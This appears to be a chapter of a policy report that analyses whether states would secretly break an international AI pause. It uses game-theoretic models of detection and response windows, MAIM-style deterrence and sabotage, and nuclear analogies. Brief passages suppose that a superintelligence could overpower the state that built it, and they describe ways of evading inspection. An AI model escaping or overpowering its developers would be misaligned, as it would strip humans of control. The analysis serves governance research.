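Better technology could ease the problem. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the aim as checking developers' claims without compromising the security of their systems or their proprietary information. For instance, a chip might report its location without revealing what it is computing, or a secure device might confirm only that a computation was legal. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects near-term research and policy changes to reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns. He is less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices, where the political obstacles are severe.

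Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they examined need years of development. They suggest that until then, governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. An agreement reached soon would therefore depend heavily on the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse.

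## When does a secret rush pay?

A state deciding whether to cheat on an AI agreement has to weigh the chance of finishing its model before anyone responds against the risk of getting caught and losing what the agreement already gives it. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. The agreement in that example also becomes easier to break as it ages, even though neither side's permitted AI improves.

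### The basic comparison

In the hypothetical case of A and B, keeping to the agreement is worth *C* to A. If A cheats and finishes before B can respond, A gets *T*. If B catches A within the response window, B restarts its development and the two race, which is worth *R* to A. Assume that *T* is greater than *C* and *C* is greater than *R*, so A would most like to get away with cheating but prefers the agreement to a race.

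If B catches A in time with probability *q*, cheating is worth on average

*qR* + (1 − *q*)*T*.

A is indifferent between cheating and complying when this equals *C*, which happens when

*q* = (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

If the agreement is worth halfway between a race and a successful breakout to A, B needs a 50 percent chance of catching A to deter a breakout. If A gets nearly as much from the agreement as it would from a breakout, a small chance is enough. An agreement that A finds barely better than a race is very hard to protect. If a breakout is worth 3.2 to A (*T*), a race 1.0 (*R*) and the agreement only 1.2 (*C*), B would have to catch A 91 percent of the time.

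### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this comparison to a verified pause like the one in Plan A. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop capability research once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, but they continue safety research. Either can secretly resume capability research, and the other can restart its own if it finds out.

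The payoffs come from a short list of assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two would share control equally under the agreement or in a race, while a successful breakout takes all of it. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So

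*C* = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

*T* = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

*R* = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

A country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. That is less than the 1.0 it would get by racing, so its threat to restart is believable. At much higher risks of catastrophe, it might prefer to wait. The formula for *q* then gives 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

To turn this into a monitoring requirement, Gan assumes that monitors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings per month. The chance that they find nothing during a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

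e^(−*mw*) × (*T* − *R*) ≤ *C* − *R*.

Taking logarithms gives

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)).

*ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The follower's window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so monitors need a detection rate of about 0.032 per month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. This slow rate is enough because a cheat gains only 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 by getting caught.

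The same monitoring would miss 68 percent of attempted breakouts. It deters a government whose values match Gan's numbers, but gives B little protection from one that wants control more than B realises or that underrates the monitors. The states in Onishi's study that went ahead with a fait accompli were often optimistic in this way.

In the example, cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. Monitors would need a detection rate of 0.19 per month, six times the deterrent rate. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times the monthly rate, which comes to about 5.2, but the agreement is only 1.5 better than a race. The highest rate either country would accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.056 per month, which would catch 49 percent of breakouts in a 12-month window.

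### Why the response window shrinks

Gan measures the follower's window as the time a secret programme would need to reach the leader's frozen capability, minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the calibration, the follower starts six months behind but takes 12 months to catch up. At first, about 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas and methods that spread from the leader, but this source runs out as the follower catches up.

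The pause stops capability research, but compute keeps doubling every six months. A programme that starts later therefore begins at the same capability with more chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so a secret programme's research capacity doubles every year. The table shows how this changes the window. Its last column gives the chance of catching a breakout if the two countries never raise the monitoring rate above its starting level.

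| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed (per month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it | Chance of detection at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 17% |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will pay to keep the agreement once it is worth less than that. This happens when the window falls below 6.89 months, after month 18.9 of the pause. Monitors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

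B could easily miss the change, because the gap between the two countries' known AI systems stays the same. A response standard that works at first can also become too slow. Suppose the parties design their monitoring to find any violation within a year. If A starts cheating in month 12 and B finds out ten months later, the monitoring has met the standard, but A overtook B more than a month earlier.

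Gan varies several of the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

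The proposed pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, a new secret programme could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so the comparison no longer applies. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

A slow restart matters because it uses up part of the window. Even if monitoring cost half as much, a two-month delay would move the last date from 31.8 to 25.4. A government that had to argue for months over whether the evidence was good enough could lose far more time than that.

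Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable without changing the window. The follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, for as long as both comply. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoffs raises *C* from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then gains less and risks more by cheating, and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The benefit disappears if also checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

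An agreement could also stop compute from growing. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a freeze on chips would keep the window constant. *AI breakout time* proposes strict oversight or even a halt at the one company that makes a key component, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a freeze would not stop secret work on better algorithms, which could also shorten the window.

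### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The follower in the main example is weak. Apart from what it learns from the leader, its research goes as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's figures, so a Chinese programme at full strength would probably move faster.

Gan therefore also makes the follower stronger while keeping it six months behind. If the follower gets only 41 percent of its early progress by learning from the leader, it catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation can't hold beyond month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader, and nothing to learn from it, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would buy. If monitoring were half the price, an agreement between them could at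 least start.

If the two countries have equally capable AI, a secret programme takes the lead immediately, so there is no catch-up time to measure. How long cooperation can hold then depends on how big a lead has to be before it is decisive. If a cheat needs to advance as far as an unrestricted programme would in its first 12 months, cooperation can hold until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, cooperation can't hold at all. If the cheat needs 18 months' progress, which in Gan's scenario takes AI from automating engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, cooperation can hold until month 22.8.

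This seems to favour agreements between unequal countries, but a strong leader can make the follower more tempted to cheat. A follower that expects to do badly in an open race also gets less from an agreement that preserves its weak position. If the leader would end up with 55 percent of control instead of half, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9.

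The leader could cheat too. In the main example, Gan fixes the leader's own window at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a leader that secretly makes 12 months' progress wins, the leader becomes harder to deter than the follower after the first day, and cooperation ends at month 12.4.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations and says there is no evidence for choosing the values of survival and control. The results depend heavily on both. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, *C* would be 4.3, *T* 6.4 and *R* 2.2. The detection probability needed for deterrence would rise from 32 to 50 percent, and cooperation would end at about month 11. B would have to guess these values for A's government, which has a strong incentive to understate how much it wants control.

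The secret programme in the model also succeeds whenever nobody catches it. A real project could run for years without either winning or attracting notice. Suppose it wins with probability *v*, gets caught with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves A where it was under the agreement. Ignoring the project's cost, starting it pays only if

*v*(*T* − *C*) > *q*(*C* − *R*).

With Gan's payoffs, a chance of detection about half as large as the chance of winning is enough to deter A. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of outright victory at under 10 percent, so a 5 percent chance of detection would be enough. But if A valued winning at 20 instead of 3.2, a 10 percent chance of winning would justify the attempt even if B was sure to catch A the other 90 percent of the time.

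Gan assumes the follower secretly resumes its whole normal programme. That would be hard under an agreement that counted chips, and a project built from hidden stock would be much smaller. In Plan A's covert branch, the project has about 0.25% of the world's compute. Gan's simpler formula for catch-up time, which leaves out growth in compute, gives about 16 months for the calibrated follower. If the follower's own research were ten times slower, the formula would give about 36 months, the length of the entire pause. The increase is less than tenfold because the follower would still be learning from the leader. This slower catch-up is probably the biggest reason to think the example's response windows are too short for an agreement with good chip tracking.

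In the model, the follower's breakout also counts as a success once it overtakes the paused leader. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower passes the leader at month 12, but it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that this breakout would not be decisive if the goal were to build such AI first. The payoffs make sense only if the follower can do something valuable with a temporary lead, such as breaking into the leader's networks, before the leader passes it again.

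Gan leaves out punishment after a successful breakout, and any penalty that A expected would lower *T*. A cheat that B catches in time also faces little penalty, since it receives the same 1.0 it would get without an agreement.

Monitoring is simpler in the model than in practice. Every finding is true and public, and a project is equally easy to find throughout. Real monitors would often see only ambiguous signs, and fewer of them after construction ended. B might also end the agreement over a false alarm, and Gan expects false findings to make cooperation harder. The model includes only the resources used for monitoring, not the security risk of inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe.

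Secret work may also become harder to detect with the same effort. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a secret weapons programme whose chance of discovery depends on how far its technology is ahead of the technology for detecting it. In the paper's scenario with transformative AI, this lead grows so large in the middle years that discovery is uncertain even on assumptions that favour the inspectors. If something similar happened under an AI agreement, the monitoring rate could fall while the response window was shrinking.

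### Other models of secret defection

Several other researchers have modelled AI agreements, but few of their models include both secrecy and a response. The closest to Gan's is a short model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which studies security processors that could prove what an AI chip has been doing. In this model, B always finds out eventually, and the agreement collapses into a race. Detection matters because it determines how big a head start the cheat has when the race begins.

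They set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. Cheating doesn't pay if

(value of winning) × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × (probability that the first to cheat wins) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, A would have to be at least 74 percent confident of winning before it cheated. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would leave the first cheat with little more than an even chance of winning, which is below both thresholds. The similarity between the 74 percent and Gan's 68 percent is mostly a coincidence, since the researchers chose the payoffs that produced both figures. Aarne and Petrie concede that they treat defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. A government that preferred defeat to extinction would have less to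 fear from a race and be somewhat more tempted to cheat.

The model raises a problem for chips that enforce the rules themselves. They would make cheating harder, but a state that got around them might gain a larger head start, because its rivals' chips would still obey the rules. Rivals could respond faster under an agreement that relied only on verification, but both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted compute ready to use. If that agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be sudden and very dangerous.

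*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the related question of whether rivals will stop in the first place. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms, which could also represent countries, develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news arrives slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops, because a firm that stopped alone would wait too long for its rival to follow.

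Faster detection doesn't always help in their model. When each side has only moderate trust that the other is rational and willing to stop, better monitoring can at first make agreement harder, because each side can keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, losing little by waiting. Monitoring has to become faster still before stopping first is safe. A firm that stops in this model can't restart, even secretly, so the model applies to whether A and B enter a pause, while Gan's applies to whether they stay in it.

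Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions under which a country that is behind races while the leader pauses, an outcome they call "Subversion". It resembles a breakout by Gan's follower, except that the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to stay ahead anyway. Each country chooses only once, so the leader can't discover that the other country is racing and respond. Roussel and colleagues say a version with several moves would be more realistic.

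Some models rank the outcomes differently. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate than break out alone. *C* is then greater than *T*, and A has no reason to cheat as long as it trusts B. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the ranking depends on whether the advantage of moving first exceeds the perceived risks of accelerating. When it doesn't, cooperation becomes more stable, although the two countries may still race.

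Researchers also disagree about whether repeated dealings would help. Gan expects that regular renewals could make an agreement easier to keep, since a cheat would also lose future cooperation. But Root (2026) models a series of games between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that repeated play makes competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate over time. Repetition usually supports cooperation when a cheated state survives to retaliate, so it may help little if one successful breakout could end the contest.

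### Starting to cheat and hurrying to finish

A government that has not yet cheated compares the gamble with complying (*C*). Once it has started, returning to the agreement may no longer be a real option, because inspectors could still find its hidden chips and false declarations. It then cares mostly about the difference between finishing and getting caught, *T* − *R*. In Gan's example this difference is 2.2, about three times the 0.7 it gains by cheating successfully instead of complying.

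A secret programme also becomes more attractive to continue once it is partly complete. When monitoring is just strong enough to make Gan's follower indifferent at the start of the pause, cheating and complying are both worth 2.5. If the follower cheats and goes unnoticed for six months, only six months of risk remain, and its chance of success rises from 68 to 83 percent. Continuing is then worth 2.8, so the follower would not go back to complying even if it could quietly shut the project down. To make stopping as attractive as continuing at that point, monitors would need to find violations at twice the original rate. Gan's model does not include this choice because it assumes that the follower can't abandon a programme once it starts.

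Going as fast as possible isn't always A's best strategy, because its chance of escaping detection depends on the monthly risk multiplied by the number of months. Halving the project's length helps only if the monthly risk less than doubles. Suppose A can finish in 24 months with a detection rate of 2 percent a month, or use more chips and finish in 12 months at 5 percent. The slow project has a 62 percent chance of going undetected, and the fast one has a 55 percent chance. Iraq accepted the same trade-off between speed and secrecy when it used a slow enrichment method in the 1980s.

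The shrinking window can even give A a reason to delay. If the monitoring rate stays at its starting level, a follower that begins in month 24 has a 17 percent chance of getting caught, compared with 32 percent if it begins on the first day. It would do better to comply at first, let its compute grow and cheat later, if enough of the pause remains. So B should not take two years without signs of cheating as proof that A has no interest in a breakout.

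Terms that deter a state from starting may not slow it down once it has begun. Matched safety research raises *C*, but this doesn't help against a government that believes it can't safely go back. Stronger monitoring makes a breakout less attractive overall, but it can increase the benefit of finishing sooner. In Gan's example, doubling the original monitoring rate raises the value of finishing a 12-month project one month sooner by more than a third. A lower *T* would weaken both the incentive to break out and the incentive to rush.

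A warning can also change how fast A wants to go. If A learns that inspectors will arrive in two months, it has a strong reason to hurry if its project is six weeks from completion. If the project needs another year, A can't finish before they arrive, so it would probably do better to shut the project down and hide the evidence.

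## Would fear of losing control, or of being attacked, hold a state back?

Gan's main example assumes that A would break out of an agreement if it could get away with it. But A might hold back for fear that its scientists would lose control of the system they were building, or that B would attack the project before they finished. Both fears would discourage some projects. However, if B is also afraid of the AI, it may be afraid to respond to a violation, and a threat of attack may lead A to hide its project better instead of giving it up.

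### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. A government would race only if it expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage. But a system able to overpower the world's strongest armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. They think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave developers the least time to learn how to control the system. A government in a race would also be tempted to move resources out of safety research.

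They add that even a superintelligence under full control would give the few people running it enormous power over their own country, which would make a coup much easier. That gives a democracy a strong reason to hold back, but it might attract a ruler who expected to run the system personally.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does and cheats only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that their argument requires, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to A, and racing is worth

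2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

A should therefore hold back if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even mediocre monitoring could give A that much confidence in B.

Another of their examples shows how a government that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China can control the system. The United States then goes ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement would change this decision only if it brought the US estimate of the chance of a Chinese breakout below 10 percent.

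Gan's payoffs suggest roughly how dangerous a breakout would have to look before A ruled it out. In the main example, a lone breakout carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and is worth 3.2 to A if it succeeds, compared with 2.5 for complying. The two would be worth the same if the chance of catastrophe were 34 percent, and at anything higher A would comply even if it were certain that B would never find out. If A valued control twice as much, the risk would have to be above 43 percent for A to comply in that situation.

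A model slightly over the MIRI draft's training limit would carry far less of that risk, so fear of losing control would do little to stop A from training one.

It is also unclear how much risk governments would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if they saw falling behind as unacceptable. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set a much stricter limit of three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower.

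American and Chinese official statements in 2026 suggest moderate concern. The incident channel and the talks on testing models imply that both governments consider serious accidents possible, but their dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Governments that put the risk at 34 percent would probably want to do more. Still, continuing to build doesn't prove that they are unafraid, since two frightened governments that distrusted each other might do the same.

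### Why a frightened state might still cheat

In an online discussion of Plan A, one participant doubted that either the United States or China would want a covert project under such a strict agreement, because two governments willing to sign it would have to be truly afraid of AI. Another participant replied that more fearful governments would agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain by exceeding it.

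Suppose the next step in AI capability would bring each country economic benefits worth 1 and extra risk worth −2. Both are better off if they ban it. But if A takes the step alone, it also gains a military edge worth 3 to A and −3 to B, so A gains 2 overall and B loses 5. If the two governments were more frightened, they might also ban an earlier, safer step, but A could be tempted to take that step alone for the same reason.

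Fear stops A only when the extra risk outweighs both the military edge and the economic benefits together. In this example, the harm to A from that risk would have to exceed 4. That seems plausible for a leap to superintelligence but much less so for a small step over the limit. The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when cheating would benefit them. This is true, but it is a reason to trust their honour, which fear of AI doesn't increase.

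Fear can also weaken B's threat to respond. In Gan's main example, the threat to restart development is believable because a race is worth more to B than waiting (1.0 against 0.6), but a more dangerous race would be worth less. With the other numbers unchanged, B would rather wait if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53 percent. A would then know that B would not respond to a violation, so better monitoring could not deter A.

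Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks from the scenario it is based on. In that scenario, a race from the first day carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and a full 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent chance. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to respond is not believable and the agreement cannot hold. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then hold until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

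In another version, where a race carries a lower, 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start. But the agreement is then only slightly better than a race, so cooperation can hold for only the first 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but the problem with B's threat is more general. An agreement may be in most danger if B fears the AI much more than A does, because A would still be tempted to break it and could expect B to hold back. A government that has told its public an AI race would be suicidal may find it hard to threaten one.

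### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

B could respond to a violation by attacking A's project instead of restarting its own. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers would do this even without a treaty. In their view, a state cannot accept a rival's superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They therefore expect states to disable threatening projects before those projects are finished, and they think a state that expects this has little reason to start one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

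They describe a ladder of responses that begins with spying and moves on to secret sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets. At the top, a state threatens targets unrelated to AI. They expect that physical attacks would rarely be necessary.

A could build its data centre underground to protect it, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. They advise governments to leave data centres exposed, build them far from cities, tell each other in advance what would trigger each response, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial site by mistake. They think a treaty with neither verification nor a threat of force behind it would be ineffective.

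Critics doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and a state can keep advancing in small steps. Hendrycks has proposed a specific red line, thousands of AI systems doing AI research without humans. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes too late, because models that help with ordinary programming also help with AI research. A state could therefore approach the line without doing anything unusual and then cross it quickly.

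Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give rivals months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them by shutting down the US power grid. That example is less reassuring for AI, because a state could gain a good deal by almost automating AI research, whereas it gains little by almost shutting down a power grid. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

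Visibility is an even bigger problem for an AI agreement, because A would be trying to hide a covert project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this the main objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could conceal its data centres or spread its training over many sites, and that outsiders might misjudge even a project they could see. MIRI says the plan to use threats to win inspections is circular, because B can't credibly threaten to attack a project that it can't see before inspections start.

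Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments made threats, and that their proposals would improve visibility. That is a fair defence of the proposals, but it doesn't give B a target. MAIM works best against very large data centres in publicly known locations, and a state that wanted to cheat would avoid using those openly.

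B might also be too afraid of war to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as close to an act of war. That would make sabotage easier to justify, though a government under attack could still disagree.

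### What sabotage would cost the violator

An attack might only delay A. MIRI notes that developers can restore a saved version of a damaged model, and that Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges in Iran, probably hit only 11 percent of those it could have. In the war games MIRI's author has seen, the two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed them down.

A may also have little to lose by ignoring the threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that giving up a project costs a state about as much as having a rival destroy it. Gan's payoffs show how much this matters. Suppose B destroys A's project and then returns to the agreement, leaving A 0.2 worse off than if it had complied all along. B would have to catch A

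(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 2.3) = 78 percent

of the time to deter it, compared with 32 percent if discovery led to a race. Destroying the project is better for B once it has caught A, because it avoids the race. But the threat deters A less, because A can expect to go back to something close to its old position. B could threaten wider damage, but this would increase the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state expecting a strong response would press on regardless of the consequences. Even if one did, they argue, threats would slow it down, because protecting a project takes money and people away from research. A state that spent heavily on protection and refused every inspection would also reveal its intentions, which would help others justify stronger measures.

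The threat of attack might not work against a covert project. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy against MAIM, in which the United States could protect its data centres, keep rivals confused about its progress, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. A state that did this would be harder to inspect and to stop.

Whether A would also hurry depends on when it expects the danger of attack to end. States that build nuclear weapons in secret hurry to finish partly because, as Narang found, no state has ever tried to destroy a small nuclear arsenal. B could still attack the chips running a trained model, so finishing training would not protect A in the same way unless the model quickly led to a powerful weapon. If B made clear that its threat would continue after training, A would have less reason to rush than if B threatened to attack only unfinished projects.

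### Attacks without proof

A threat of attack works best when each side can see what the other is building. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can make a military investment that would rapidly shift the balance of power, and a rival that can start a war to prevent the shift. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of war deters it and there is peace. If the rival might not detect it, the state may be tempted to invest and present the shift as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, and may attack even without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

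A simplified version shows how complying states can end up under attack. Suppose that A finishing the system would harm B by 10 units, and that attacking would certainly prevent this but harm B by 3 units. B has no evidence of whether A is building the system, so it should attack if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that A is. If A never built one, B would never attack, so A could build safely. But B would always attack if A always built one, and A's effort would be wasted. The only stable outcome is for A to build 30 percent of the time and for B to attack some of the time. Seventy percent of B's attacks would then hit a country that was keeping its promise.

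These mistakes become more common when B loses less by attacking. If an attack lowered B's payoff by only 1, A would build the system 10 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the attacks would be mistakes. Cyberattacks that B could carry out secretly and at little risk might therefore deter more violations but also make innocent states more likely to be attacked. A state that expected to be attacked anyway would have less reason to comply.

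Real governments usually have some evidence, and better evidence lets B attack only if A has broken the agreement. In the model, both sides still have reason to want inspections in an agreement that relies on force, because B needs to find violations and A needs a way to prove it has committed none.

### Iraq after 1981 and Iran since 2025

Iraq is the best-studied case of a government that reacted to an attack by hiding its work. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in June 1981 led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

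Israel's attack on the reactor encouraged secrecy and probably strengthened Saddam Hussein's wish for a bomb, but it didn't make Iraq rush to build one. Iraq's crash programme began nine years later, after it invaded Kuwait. Historians still disagree about how much time Israel gained. On one view, the reactor wouldn't have led to a bomb anyway, because it was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and Iraq's suppliers would probably have cut off its fuel if they had caught it trying.

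Attacks don't always have this effect. Syria is not known to have restarted its programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues that limited strikes may halt a programme for a time, but that a state with advanced nuclear abilities may respond by trying harder. An attack can also push the work into secrecy and leave the attacker wrongly believing it has solved the problem.

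Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but never let inspectors visit. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again in a war that began on 28 February 2026.

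The attacks did severe damage, but outsiders now know much less about what remains. By June 2026 the IAEA had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). In November it still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025.

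The attacks seem to have made it harder to tell whether Iran is rushing to build a bomb. None of this proves that it is, and it is too early to say how much time the attacks gained. If B bombed one of A's data centres, A might likewise send the inspectors home, and B would then have to search for any remaining chips without them.

Iran's case differs from that of A and B in two important ways. Enriched uranium keeps for a very long time, but chips wear out (one participant in the Plan A discussion thought most would fail after about five years of use). If A couldn't replace its chips, its hidden stock would slowly lose its value. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If A were China or the United States, attacking it would be much riskier for B.

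### How a leader might reassure its rival

A state may also want to attack or cheat because it fears what its rival will do with powerful AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it gained AI powerful enough to threaten their survival, or if they believed it soon would. The United States might lower the risk of a preventive war by showing that it would not use the AI to threaten them.

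A promise of restraint from the United States would be hard to believe for two reasons. First, AI might reduce how much the country stands to lose by breaking it. A president with overwhelming military power might not care about the damage to the country's reputation that a president today might fear. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Second, American intentions could change, which they call the type shift problem. Elections bring new people to power, and leaders already in office may become more ambitious as their power grows.

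Patell and Guest consider two ways the US government could make its restraint more believable. It could send costly signals, such as public commitments that would embarrass it if it broke them. This might not be enough, since American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefits. The government could also take steps that would make an attack on its rivals' survival very difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Their more practical ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and changing who within the government can authorise the use of powerful systems.

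If a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, they think these measures would probably fail. A more realistic rival would be unsure, so the measures would not need to reduce its fear as much. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 90 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The combined chance is about 32 percent. If reassurance cut the last figure to 60 percent, the combined chance would fall to 21 percent. A rival that would attack at 30 percent would now hold back, even though it still thought the United States would probably use the advantage against it if it got there first.

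Reassurance might also need to last only until the rival caught up or found another way to protect itself. Other researchers have proposed measures that would help it protect itself. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends resilience and mutual restraint instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that states have less to gain by attacking it.

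Patell and Guest discuss a leader outside any agreement, but reassurance could also matter within one. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, A cheats only because it doubts B. If B could convince A that it had no covert project and would not exploit a lead, A would lose its main reason to start a covert project. Reassurance would not restrain A if it wanted dominance for its own sake. And if others discovered A's covert project, A would struggle to reassure them, because it had already broken the promise that its rivals could check most easily.

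## How can an agreement bring detection and response before completion?

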